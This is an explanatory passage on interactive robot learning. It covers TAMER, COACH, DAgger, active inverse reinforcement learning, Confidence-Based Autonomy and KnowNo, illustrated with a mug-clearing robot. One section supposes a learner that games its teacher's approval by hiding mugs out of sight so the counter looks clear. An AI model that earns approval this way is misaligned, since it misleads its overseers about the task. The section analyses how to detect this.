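Knox and colleagues also used TAMER to teach Nexi, the wheeled humanoid robot, both to follow its teacher and to keep away. The same software could learn these opposite behaviours because its only goal comes from the teacher's presses.

A weighted sum of features works when an engineer can list the features that matter, but a camera image consists of tens of thousands of numbers, none of which means much alone. Deep TAMER therefore replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Warnell and colleagues tested it on the bowling game, where each state was a pair of screen images containing 51,200 numbers. To keep the teaching short, they first trained one part of the network, without feedback, to compress these images to 100 numbers. The teacher's presses then only had to train a small network that took the 100 numbers as input.

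Deep TAMER also learns from each press more than once. The original TAMER learns from a press when it arrives, while Deep TAMER stores the press with the steps it might refer to and reuses it later. Deep TAMER updates from stored presses every 10 steps, while people gave a new signal about every 25. When a press might refer to several steps, TAMER compares the press with a weighted sum of its predictions for those steps. Deep TAMER instead compares the press with each step's prediction separately and gives more weight to the steps the press more likely refers to.

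After a 10-minute practice session, nine people each trained a player for 15 minutes. The players' average score passed their teachers' within 7 minutes, and six of the nine ended up better than the person who had trained them. Nine people using the original TAMER on the same images made no progress in the same time, and neither did two deep reinforcement learning methods without a teacher. People can evidently judge a bowling throw better than they can make one, and a learner trained on their demonstrations would not benefit from this.

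The experiment covered one game with four actions. Random play in a simulator easily produced the images for the compression stage, but a robot would have to collect images of its own kitchen.

### Combining predicted approval with a task reward

TAMER learns quickly at first, but learners with a task reward often end up performing better. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get both advantages. ("MDP reward" in the title means the task reward.) They had people train TAMER on Mountain Car, kept the finished prediction function Ĥ, and used it to help Sarsa learn from the task reward. They tried eight ways of doing this, and four were largely successful.

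Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, compared those four on two simulated tasks, Mountain Car and one in which a cart must move to keep a pole upright on top of it. To succeed fully, a combination had to beat both TAMER alone and Sarsa alone, over the whole run and again at the end of it. The weight β sets the influence of predicted approval.

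| Combination | Use of predicted approval | Mountain Car | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds βĤ to the task reward | Won 3 of 4 | No significant change from Sarsa alone |
| Q augmentation | Adds βĤ to the Q-values for both choosing and learning | Won 3 of 4 | Won 4 of 4 |
| Action biasing | Adds βĤ to the Q-values only for choosing an action | Won 4 of 4 | Won 4 of 4 |
| Control sharing | Takes TAMER's action with probability β | Won 4 of 4 | Won 4 of 4 |

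Action biasing and control sharing were also the least sensitive to the choice of β. Both influence which actions the robot tries, but its Q-values still reflect only the task reward. Reward shaping, the method used with Sophie, changes the Q-values and did worst. One of the eight combinations tested in 2010 used a version of potential-based shaping, but it was not among the four that succeeded.

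Knox and Stone treat the teacher's approval here as guidance and the task reward as the only goal, so they shrink β over time. In the 2010 experiments, it fell by 2 percent after each attempt. As β shrinks, the task reward can eventually override what the teacher wants. Suppose the teacher wants the robot to leave the mug, but the Q-values are 1 for the shelf and the dishwasher and 0 for leaving it. Predicted approval is 1 for leaving and −1 for the other two. Under action biasing, leaving scores β and the alternatives score 1 − β, so the robot leaves the mug only while β is above 0.5. If β starts at 1, it falls below 0.5 after 35 attempts, and the robot starts clearing the mug away again.

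This combination therefore suits a household only if the task reward specifies the goal correctly. Deciding between the shelf and the dishwasher is easier, because their Q-values are equal and even a small β is enough to settle the choice. For teachers who want to intervene during learning, Knox and Stone developed a version that raises the influence of predicted approval in states where the teacher has recently given feedback and slowly lowers it everywhere else. The teacher could then restore the rule about leaving the mug, but only temporarily.

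### When praise fades as the robot improves

TAMER works best if a teacher's response to the same action in the same state stays about the same. Knox and Stone doubted from the beginning that it would. They called human reward a moving target, because people raise their standards as a learner improves, and recommended prediction methods that give recent feedback more weight. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether responses change in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, and concluded that robots need a different kind of learning algorithm.

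They hired people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest path that avoided the green squares. Participants learned beforehand that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and saw examples of each. After every step they set a slider between −50, for punishment, and 50, for praise and treats. The dogs followed a script, performing at the announced level for two runs. In the third run, every dog took the "alright" route, a detour that avoids the green squares. The table gives the responses to the first step of the third run.

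| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step earned approval from people who had seen worse and disapproval from everyone else. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such responses resemble the advantage of an action over the robot's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the average of these Q-values, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action.

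Suppose the teacher values putting the mug on the shelf at 1, putting it in the dishwasher at 0.5 and leaving it at 0. A robot that always leaves mugs has V = 0, so the advantage is 1 for the shelf and 0.5 for the dishwasher. Once the robot uses the shelf 90 percent of the time and leaves the mug otherwise, V is 0.9, and the advantage falls to 0.1 for the shelf and −0.4 for the dishwasher. The teacher wants the same things as before, but now gives little praise for using the shelf and criticizes using the dishwasher.

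The dog experiment shows that people take the learner's past behaviour into account, but their feedback matches the advantage only loosely. When a dog always takes the detour, taking it again has an advantage of 0, yet participants with this dog gave the harshest response on average. They were probably also comparing the dog's route with the perfect one. Telling participants how good their dog was may also have encouraged them to judge by improvement.

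TAMER handles fading praise badly. In the mug example, suppose earlier presses have brought its predictions to 0.8 for the shelf and 0.3 for the dishwasher, and the teacher now responds to the shelf with a mild 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction for the shelf drops to 0.45 and, after a second mild response, to 0.275. This is below the prediction for the dishwasher, so the robot switches, even though the teacher praised the shelf both times. Criticism of the dishwasher would send it back, but only after it had made a mistake. Giving recent presses more weight, as Knox and Stone recommend, makes the switch come sooner.

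Teachers can praise less often over time without causing this harm, because TAMER does not learn from silence. The harm can occur when they praise just as often but more weakly.

The alternative from MacGlashan and colleagues, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no prediction of approval. It adjusts the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of numbers that determine the policy, f is the teacher's feedback, and ∇ log π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely. In the simplest case, θ contains one preference for each action, and the softmax formula turns these preferences into probabilities. Feedback f on an action raises its preference by αf(1 − π), where π is the action's current probability, and lowers the preferences of the others.

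With α = 0.5, the mild response of 0.1 raises the probability of the shelf only slightly, from 0.9 to 0.901. Any positive feedback makes the action more likely, whatever the teacher gave before, and once praise has faded to nothing, the policy stays as it is. The weakness is that if a teacher keeps praising the dishwasher because it is better than leaving the mug out, every press makes the robot more likely to choose the dishwasher again, and it may rarely try the shelf.

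Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave suboptimally whether feedback follows the desired policy, a reward or the advantage, even though it was designed for one of these. They proved that a variant, E-COACH, converges for all three.

### COACH and TAMER on the same robot

MacGlashan and colleagues trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds, and the teacher used a games controller to give feedback of +1, −1 or +4. To handle the delay between an action and the teacher's response, COACH applied each press to what the robot had done about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with diminishing strength, to the actions before that. For +1 and −1, the strength halved about every half second. For +4, halving took nearly four minutes,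 so a single press could reinforce everything the robot had done in a training session.

COACH learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones, such as following a pink ball, but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. One required the robot to go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. Training on the cylinder had erased part of what TAMER had learned about the ball, so the robot drifted off course. In the other, the teacher used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder and then pressed +4, which has no equivalent in TAMER.

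The researchers also reproduced the forgetting on purpose. They used many rapid presses to train TAMER to stay still when it saw the ball, and then to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward. The single press was so much weaker than the earlier bursts that it lowered the prediction for staying still below the one for driving forward.

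The comparison favours COACH in one respect, because the only teacher was one of the researchers, who deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved and varied the strength of that praise. COACH was built for this style of teaching. The forgetting would still affect an ordinary teacher who excitedly presses five times on the first success and only once on the tenth. It appears in the log when the robot abandons a correct action right after being praised for it. Limiting each response to one press of fixed size reduces the risk, although people may still switch from praise to criticism as their standards rise.

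*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep neural networks and adds an initial training stage that needs no teacher. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes an unrelated method, also called COACH, that does predict the teacher's feedback and uses the prediction to decide how far to change the policy after each signal.

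### Pleasing the teacher without doing the task

A robot that learns only from approval cannot tell when the approval was a mistake. Suppose the mug robot pushes a mug behind the toaster, and the teacher, glancing in from the door, sees a clear counter and presses +1. TAMER and COACH would both make the robot more likely to hide the next mug.

The published experiments offer indirect evidence of a milder version of this problem, in which people approve of mediocre work. Most of the Tetris teachers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't believe they could improve the player further. The genetic algorithm's best mean was almost 9,000 times the teachers' mean at game 3. The teachers may have been right about what they could achieve with two keys and a weighted sum of features, so low standards may not explain the whole gap. But Knox and Stone list low standards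 and boredom among the usual flaws of human reward. Knox and colleagues had observed informally that teachers seldom have one exact policy in mind, accept any that seems good enough, and may accept a wider range when they get bored.

The experimenters took precautions against this in Mountain Car. Their instructions, which Knox and Stone published, listed people settling for "good enough" as one of the biggest dangers to the results. Teachers therefore had to drive the car themselves until they knew what a nearly optimal run looked like. After training, they watched 50 more attempts in a sped-up simulation, and if the car got stuck, they slowed the simulation down and criticised the car. Even so, adding a task reward to the predicted approval improved performance further, so the car had not learned the whole task from the teachers' approval.

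The bowling players are counterevidence, since most of them surpassed their teachers. Those teachers could see how many pins had fallen and usually waited for the count before pressing. A household teacher who waits to see where the mug ends up will also judge more accurately, but the software then needs a longer delay interval and spreads each press over more actions.

A robot that hides mugs earns as much approval as one that puts them away, so rising approval can't reveal the problem. Detecting it requires a measure of performance that isn't used in the learning. In Tetris, that measure was the number of lines cleared. In the kitchen, somebody could count the mugs on the shelf and in the dishwasher at the end of the day to see whether any are missing.

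## Deciding when the robot should ask for an action

A teacher who can only approve or disapprove has to wait until the robot happens to try the right action. If the robot asks for an action, the teacher can name the right one at once.

The robot usually asks what to do in its current state, but it can also ask about a state it has only imagined. In *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh study a learner that can ask about possible future states, including some it may never reach. A mug robot could ask about half-full mugs while it is idle, although the teacher would have to picture the mug from a description. Both kinds of question take the teacher's time, so the robot needs a rule for when to ask.

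### Control by confidence on a robot dog

One such rule is to ask when confidence is low. Grollman and Jenkins built Dogged Learning in 2007 to let a robot switch smoothly between learning from a person and acting alone. Grollman (2010), in *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks*, his dissertation, describes the procedure, which repeats many times a second:

1. The robot sends what it perceives, such as the position and size of a coloured ball, to the teacher's screen and to the learning program.
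2. The learning program proposes a command and attaches a confidence between 0 and 100 percent.
3. A command from the teacher has a confidence of 100 percent. If the teacher gives none, the teacher's confidence is 0.
4. A default controller, which makes the robot stand still, always has a confidence of 10 percent.
5. The robot carries out the command with the highest confidence. It also learns from that command, unless the learning program proposed it.

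The exception in the last step prevents the program from becoming ever more confident in its own output. The teacher can take over at any time, and when the program's confidence drops below 10 percent, the robot stops and waits for a demonstration. On the Sony Aibo, coloured lights in the ears showed who was in control, and lights on the back showed the program's confidence.

The first Aibo lessons included mimicry and looking for a ball. In *Learning Robot Soccer from Demonstration*, Grollman and Jenkins then taught the robot dog to walk, trap a ball under its chin, approach a ball, and approach and trap it in one sequence. After the first successful approach, they moved the ball and let the robot try alone. It kept reaching situations unlike its examples, where its confidence fell and it often failed to slow down or move its head. Short demonstrations at those moments corrected the mistakes.

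The only teacher was one of the researchers, who judged success by watching. The commands came from a hand-written program that the teacher switched on and off. The experiments therefore show that a robot can learn from brief, well-timed lessons, but not that ordinary people can provide them.

In the soccer experiments, the learning program calculated its confidence by comparing the current state with stored examples. With one stored example, the variance of the predicted command, which measures its uncertainty, is

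variance = 1.01 − k²/1.01

Here k is the similarity of the two states, from 1 for identical states to almost 0 for very different ones. The variance is 0.02 when k is 1, 0.76 when k is 0.5 and 1.01 when k is 0. The formula does not include the stored command, so this kind of confidence measures how familiar a state is, and a bad example raises it as much as a good one.

### Why answers in the robot's own states are worth more

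The Aibo's corrections covered situations that its own actions had led to, few of which would have appeared in further demonstrations of a perfect approach. Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed this difference in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* and derived the result mentioned at the beginning, that errors can grow with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of the robot's policy and J(π*) that of the teacher's. If the robot copies demonstrations and disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states on the teacher's trajectories, then

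J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With 100 steps and an average error rate of 1 percent, the extra cost can reach 100² × 0.01 = 100, the highest total that 100 steps allow. This can happen when all the errors fall on one step. For example, a robot might always take a wrong turn at the first step but know the right action at the other 99. It leaves the demonstrated route immediately, so the rest of what it has learned is useless.

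*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a less extreme example. A learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before it. During training, it is always given the correct previous item, and it makes a mistake 1 percent of the time. When it uses its own predictions instead, a mistake carries over to the following items until another mistake cancels it. The paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 items, compared with one if mistakes did not carry over.

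If ε is instead the error rate in the states that the robot itself visits, the bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher's policy takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the extra cost for 100 steps and a 1 percent error rate is at most 1.

The size of u depends on whether the teacher's policy can recover from the robot's mistakes. A robot that stops in front of the wrong cupboard loses a few steps, but one that drops the mug can't repair the damage. In the worst case, u is as large as T, and the bound returns to 100. The comparison also assumes that the robot can reach a 1 percent error rate in the states it visits. This is harder because the robot must learn how to recover from mistakes as well as how to do the task.

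Ross and colleagues turned the argument into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The teacher first demonstrates the task, and the robot trains a policy on the demonstrations. The robot then runs this policy and records every state it visits, and the teacher supplies the right action for each one. The robot adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats these steps. At the end, it keeps the policy that performs best in a separate test.

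For DAgger, Ross and colleagues prove a bound of uTε plus a constant, so the extra cost in the example is still of order 1. They assume that the training error is strongly convex and that the type of policy being trained can fit the teacher's answers. The bound holds for at least one of the policies produced during training, not necessarily the last. With only a few runs per round, the proof also requires the number of rounds to grow with T², which is 10,000 for 100 steps, before any constant factors.

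DAgger needed far fewer rounds in practice. In one test, a person taught a program to steer a kart around a track that floats in space. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images with the correct steering. A learner that only copied the person's laps did not improve with more data, since the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. The DAgger kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes the policies from different rounds at random, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

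The lack of recovery demonstrations was clearer in the platform game Super Mario Bros. The teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A learner that copied it sometimes got stuck against an obstacle, because no demonstration included that position. With DAgger, the planner also supplied actions for these positions, which taught the learner to get free.

The kart's steering changed five times a second and a lap took a little over three minutes, so fifteen laps amount to 50 minutes of teaching and about 15,000 answers. This is practical with a joystick, but a household teacher answering questions about mugs will expect the robot to choose which questions to ask.

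### Asking where the possible rewards disagree

A robot can select its questions by working out what the teacher might want. Inferring a reward function from someone's actions is known as inverse reinforcement learning. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the learner control over which actions it sees. Starting from a few demonstrations, their method works as follows:

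1. The software draws a sample of reward functions, with those that explain the teacher's actions better appearing more often. It assumes that the teacher follows the softmax choice rule, with Q-values as the values of the actions.
2. For each sampled reward function, it calculates the best policy.
3. In every state, it measures how much these policies disagree.
4. It asks the teacher what to do in the state with the most disagreement, adds the answer to the data and starts again.

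The software measures disagreement with entropy. For each action, it sorts the probabilities that the policies give that action into bins and calculates the entropy of the binned distribution. It then averages these entropies over the actions. The table shows the results for ten sampled reward functions when the only actions are the dishwasher and the shelf.

| Object | Recommend dishwasher | Recommend shelf | Mean entropy |
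|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty mug | 10 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Plate | 9 | 1 | 0.47 bits |
| Rinsed mug | 5 | 5 | 1 bit |

The robot asks about the rinsed mug. If the robot could also leave objects where they are, and no sample recommended this, the entropy for the rinsed mug would be 0.67 bits, because the third action would add 0 to the average. The order of the three objects would stay the same.

Suppose the teacher answers "shelf". If each reward function gives its preferred action a Q-value of 1 and the other action 0, and the scale of the softmax rule is 3, the answer has a probability of 0.95 under the five reward functions that favour the shelf and 0.05 under the others. After the update, those five together have 95 percent of the probability, and the entropy for the rinsed mug falls to 0.28 bits.

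The method can also distinguish between uncertainty about which action is best and a tie between equally good actions. If all ten reward functions assign the same value to the shelf and the dishwasher, each of the ten policies chooses either one with a probability of 0.5. Because the policies agree, the entropy is 0 and the robot doesn't ask. A robot that measured only how evenly a policy splits its choices would ask an unnecessary question.

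Lopes and colleagues report that, in simulations, choosing the questions this way generally reduced the data needed to learn the reward function. The calculation requires a model of how the robot's actions change the world, and the number of samples it uses grows roughly with the square of the number of quantities in the reward function. For large problems, they propose sampling only near the best-fitting reward function, which is faster but can miss a very different reward function that fits almost as well.

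In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes (2013) later proposed another way to choose informative questions. Lopes and Montesano cite this work as showing that a robot can combine questions about actions with questions about the reward.

### What an answer is worth

The state with the most disagreement isn't always the one where an answer helps most. Suppose a correctly placed object is worth 1 to the household and a misplaced one 0. If the robot follows the majority of its reward functions, it can expect 0.9 per plate. A reliable answer would raise this to 1, a gain of 0.1. The gain for each rinsed mug is 0.5, and a robot that chooses questions by entropy would ask about the mug because its reward functions disagree more there. But if the household uses 100 plates a month and leaves out ten rinsed mugs, the answer about plates is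 worth 10 a month and the answer about mugs only 5.

Cohn and colleagues choose questions by this kind of value. For each possible question, their algorithm calculates how much each answer the teacher might give would improve the robot's expected return, and weights the improvements by the probability of each answer. The robot can also use the result to decide not to ask. If interrupting the teacher is as bad as having 7 fewer objects correctly placed, the robot should ask the question about plates but not the one about rinsed mugs.

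They compared this algorithm with the entropy method and with random questions in Puddle World, a grid of 441 squares where Lopes and colleagues had also tested their method. The learner had to find out where two regions lay and whether each brought reward or penalty. There were 2,500 possible reward functions, and the learner could ask up to five questions. The results depended on the discount factor.

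| Discount factor | Value-based questions compared with the entropy method |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Better for all five questions; the entropy method did about as well as random questions |
| 0.9 | Better for questions 2 to 4 |
| 0.99 | Smaller difference; the entropy method was ahead after questions 4 and 5 |
| 0.999 | Better again |

With a discount factor of 0.2, only the first few moves matter, so the learner should ask about squares near its starting point. The entropy method does not favor these squares and may ask about a distant one that contributes almost nothing to the return. At 0.999, the learner will spend a very long time near its goal, and the value-based method concentrates on finding the best place there. The result at 0.99 is possible because both methods choose one question at a time, and the best next question does not always belong to the best set of five.

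The teacher in this experiment was a program that always gave the correct answer, so the experiment compared ways of choosing questions and did not test whether people can answer them. Value-based selection takes much more computation. When computing time was limited, a combination of the two methods could outperform either one alone.

A fixed limit on questions is easier to enforce with a confidence threshold. The kart made 300 steering decisions a minute, so a threshold that flagged the least confident 1 percent would produce three requests a minute. Limiting the robot to one request every ten minutes means flagging one decision in 3,000. An engineer can sort the confidences in last week's log and set the threshold so that one in 3,000 falls below it.

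Such a threshold keeps requests within the budget only while the robot's surroundings resemble last week's. In a new kitchen, most states are unfamiliar, and the robot could use up a day's requests early in the day. When it has no requests left, it needs a safe action to fall back on. A robot handling a mug can leave the mug and add the question to a list, but a moving kart still has to choose how to steer.

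### The burden on the person

How much a question burdens the person depends on when the robot asks and what the person has to work out, although we have so far treated all questions as equally burdensome. According to Lopes and Montesano, most methods ask whenever the robot needs information or is very uncertain, while a more advanced one asks only when trying an action would be too risky. They also mention a comparison by Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) of robots with and without the option of asking, and a study by Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) of three types of question: about labels, demonstrations and features.

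A robot that handles mugs could ask a label question, such as "Does this mug belong on the shelf?", which needs only a yes or no. A demonstration question, such as "Can you show me what to do with a mug that still has tea in it?", requires the person to get up or take the controls. With a feature question, such as "Does it matter whether the mug has been rinsed?", the robot asks what the rule depends on.

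Feature questions can greatly reduce the number of questions a robot needs to ask. Ten yes-or-no properties, such as rinsed or not and chipped or not, define 1,024 kinds of mug. A robot that assumed no connection between the kinds would need an answer for each one. If the teacher first goes through the ten properties and says that only rinsing matters, the robot needs just two action requests, one for a rinsed mug and one for an unrinsed mug, for a total of 12 questions. This depends on people being able to state their own rules, and someone may sincerely say that only rinsing matters but still treat a guest's mug differently.

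The timing of a request can also make it harder to answer. Grollman warns that when a robot suddenly hands control to a person because its confidence is low, the person may be busy and not know what the robot is doing. By the time they understand the situation, it may have changed so much that the robot no longer needs the answer. The interruptions also disrupt the person's own work, and frequent ones become annoying. His dissertation includes no formal user study, so it doesn't establish how many interruptions people will accept.

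### Missing questions and misleading answers

A robot that asks for an action only when its confidence is low won't ask about the mistakes it makes confidently. Grollman notes that a robot can do the wrong thing with high confidence and the right thing with low confidence. Active inverse reinforcement learning has the same weakness if all the sampled reward functions share an error. Suppose none of them depends on whether a mug's owner is coming back. Putting a mug of warm tea in the dishwasher may then be the best action under all of them, and the robot will have no reason to ask.

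The teacher can find such mistakes by reviewing a random sample of the robot's decisions, including those it was confident about. If 50 randomly chosen decisions contain no error, the teacher can be 95 percent certain that the true error rate is below 6 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent with the same certainty takes about 300 decisions without an error. A falling number of requests is a good sign only if the number of failed tasks is also falling.

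Some requests have no useful answer because the robot and the person have different information. Grollman therefore had his teachers control the robot using a screen that showed only what the robot perceived. If they could do the task that way, the robot's perceptions were in principle sufficient for learning it. The teachers could still have information the robot lacked, because people also remember what happened earlier. In the Super Mario Bros. experiment, the planner that supplied the answers had full access to the game's internal state, but the learner did not.

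If the teacher's answers depend on information the robot lacks, they will look contradictory in the robot's data. Suppose the Aibo's learning program stores the same state twice, once with the command −1 for a left turn and once with +1 for a right turn. It predicts the average, 0, so the robot goes straight. The second example of the state also lowers the variance from 0.020 to 0.015, which makes the program more confident in a command the teacher never gave.

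Grollman and Jenkins encountered a version of this when they taught the complete ball sequence. At one point, the robot's inputs were the same whether it was still looking for the ball or already trapping it, and attempts to teach the sequence failed. They suspected that the teaching program was using information hidden from the learner. Once they added an input specifying the current stage, the robot learned the sequence. If a robot keeps making the same mistake after several careful answers, an engineer should look for a missing input before asking the teacher for more answers.

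Ignoring a request can cause a similar problem. In Dogged Learning, a default controller keeps the robot still while it waits for help, and the learning program treats that command as an example. Grollman acknowledges that this biases what the robot learns. By the variance formula, even one such example makes the state familiar. The next time the robot sees a mug in that position, it may stand still with high confidence instead of asking for help. Excluding the default command from the training data would prevent this, and the robot would keep asking until somebody answered.

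## Asking the person to settle between candidate actions

If the robot has narrowed its choice to two or three actions, it can name them and let the teacher pick. Picking takes less thought than answering an open request for an action, but it helps only if one of the named actions is right.

A robot that is uncertain because the state is ambiguous can offer a useful shortlist, since the candidates are the different actions the teacher has already chosen and the right one is probably among them. If the state is unfamiliar instead, such as the first teapot after a series of mugs, any candidates the robot named would be guesses.

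### Two tests before acting alone

Chernova and Veloso's system, Confidence-Based Autonomy, tests for these two kinds of doubt separately. Its policy is a classifier, a program that learns from demonstrations which action to take in each state. For each new state, it returns an action and its confidence in that action. The robot acts alone only if the state passes both tests.

The first test measures the distance from the current state to the nearest demonstrated one. The state counts as unfamiliar if this distance is more than three times the average distance between a demonstration and its nearest neighbour. If that average is 2, for example, the limit is 6. Low confidence would not reliably identify unfamiliar states. When the demonstrations of an action form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the middle, where they have no data.

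The second test compares the confidence with a threshold. Earlier systems, including Dogged Learning, used a single threshold that somebody chose by hand. Chernova and Veloso show a case in which the classifier separates two actions perfectly, but a fixed threshold still marks 28 percent of the demonstrations as uncertain. The same threshold can be too low where the demonstrations of two actions overlap. Their software therefore calculates a threshold for each of the classifier's decision boundaries:

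1. It trains the classifier on part of the demonstrations and tests it on the rest.
2. It collects the mistakes that each boundary produced.
3. It sets the boundary's threshold to the average confidence of those mistakes, or to 0 if there were none.

Suppose the classifier wrongly chose "shelf" three times, with confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The threshold for "shelf" becomes their average, 0.7. The robot will now ask in the first two cases but could still repeat the third mistake. Using the highest confidence instead would be more cautious, but one noisy demonstration could then cause many unnecessary questions.

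If a state fails either test, the robot pauses and the teacher names the right action. If the state passes both but the robot still chooses wrongly, the teacher can name the action it should have taken. The software stores the state in which the robot made its decision and attaches the correction to it. For example, a driver who notices that the car is too close to the one in front can tell it that it should have changed lanes earlier.

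### Learning to drive on a busy highway

Chernova and Veloso tested the system in a driving simulator. The learner's car travels at 60 mph among cars going 20 to 40 mph. It can't brake, so it has to weave between them. Five times a second, the learner chooses whether to stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. It receives its own lane and the distance to the nearest car in each of the three traffic lanes, with some noise added.

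Every method in the table started from the same 300 demonstrations, about a minute of driving. The last column gives the share of time the car spent touching another car on a test road of 1,000 steps.

| Source of further demonstrations | Total demonstrations | Time in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher chooses when to demonstrate | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Robot asks, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
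| Robot asks, calculated thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher corrects mistakes only | 547 | 0% |
| Robot asks and teacher corrects | 703 | 0% |

After the shared start, the teacher who chose when to demonstrate gave 1,000 demonstrations, while the robot with calculated thresholds asked for 204. She saw no confidence values and could not correct past mistakes, so she had to guess which examples would help. At 600 demonstrations, the car she was teaching was in collision 38.8 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent if it had just driven straight ahead in the middle lane.

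The robot with calculated thresholds stopped asking while it was still hitting other cars. It was confident when it made these mistakes, typically merging too close to another car, and only corrections removed them. Learning from corrections alone also needed fewer demonstrations than the full system. About 150 of the full system's requests only raised the robot's confidence in actions it would have taken anyway. But the robot that learned only from corrections had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the full system, and its teacher had to watch constantly. The researchers slowed the simulation from five frames a second to two so that she could correct the robot accurately.

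In the full system, the robot requested 83 percent of the demonstrations, mostly in the first few minutes. Of the last 100 demonstrations, 73 were corrections. A household teacher should therefore expect to answer questions at first and to supervise later, when the robot asks fewer questions and appears to need less attention.

The only teacher was one of the two researchers, who knew how the system worked. The collision rates also differ only slightly. Rates of 1.9 and 2.7 percent amount to 19 and 27 steps, so one long scrape could account for the gap. The numbers of demonstrations differ much more, although the teacher also had to judge when to stop when she chose the moments for demonstrations herself.

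### When both actions are right

If several actions are equally good in a state, answering the robot's question doesn't make the robot less likely to ask again. Chernova's doctoral thesis, *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration* (2009), describes teaching QRIO, a small humanoid robot made by Sony, to walk around a post. When the robot stands directly in front of the post, left and right are both fine, and the teacher picks one arbitrarily. About half the answers are "left", however many the teacher gives, so the classifier's confidence stays near one half and the robot asks every time it stands there.

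The teacher could list all the acceptable actions in every answer, but that would be more work. Chernova and Veloso's method, which they published in 2008, finds such choices in ordinary answers that name a single action. It runs whenever the classifier retrains:

1. The software collects the demonstrations that the classifier can't classify confidently.
2. It links those that lie close together, within 1.5 times the average nearest-neighbour distance.
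3. If a linked group has more than three demonstrations and at least two different actions, the software labels the whole group as a choice, such as "left or right".
4. It retrains the classifier with these labels and then restores the original ones. A choice that arose from too little data can therefore disappear at the next update.

In a region with such a label, the robot picks one of the actions at random, weighted by how often the teacher chose each. Chernova compared the system with and without this method on 50 recorded walks, presented in 20 random orders. The robot became confident everywhere in 20 percent of the tests without the method and 90 percent with it, and the average number of demonstrations fell from 100 to 67. Of the 33 demonstrations saved, 28 were in regions with several good actions.

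A robot can be confident everywhere and still act incorrectly, and the experiment did not measure accuracy. As Chernova notes, sensor noise and human error produce the same pattern in the data as a free choice. So do answers that depend on something the robot can't perceive, such as whether a mug has been rinsed. If the method labels such answers as a free choice, the robot will stop asking and put many mugs in the wrong place. Before the software accepts a new choice, the robot should ask the teacher whether both actions are acceptable.

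### Letting a language model propose the options

Confidence-Based Autonomy chooses among a fixed set of actions. A large language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next, can propose actions for objects that nobody has demonstrated, but such models often give high probabilities to wrong answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces KnowNo, a system that checks the model's probabilities against cases with known answers before using them to decide when to ask.

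The language model receives the person's instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then has to choose a letter, and the software reads the model's probability for each one. Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences would be less fair, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

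A statistical method called conformal prediction decides which options remain open. It needs calibration cases, which are situations with known right answers. The error score of a case is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. With 19 cases and a target of 90 percent, the method takes the score at rank

(19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18

counting from the smallest. If the 18th smallest score is 0.80, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

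Suppose the model gives "shelf" a probability of 0.48, "dishwasher" 0.41 and "leave" 0.11. The robot drops "leave" and asks the person to choose between the shelf and the dishwasher. If "dishwasher" had a probability of 0.85, it would be the only option left, and the robot would proceed without asking.

The 18th score is the right one because of how the new situation's error score ranks among the 19 calibration scores. If all 20 cases come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it has an 18/20 probability of being among the 18 smallest. In that case, it is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score, and the right option stays in the set.

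This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. A worse model has larger error scores, which lower the cut-off and leave more options open, so the robot asks more often. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen tasks, GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E. With a target of 85 percent, it reached a planning success rate of 87 percent, but it asked for help in 86 percent of cases. A version of Google's PaLM 2 reached 86 percent and asked for help in 67 percent of cases.

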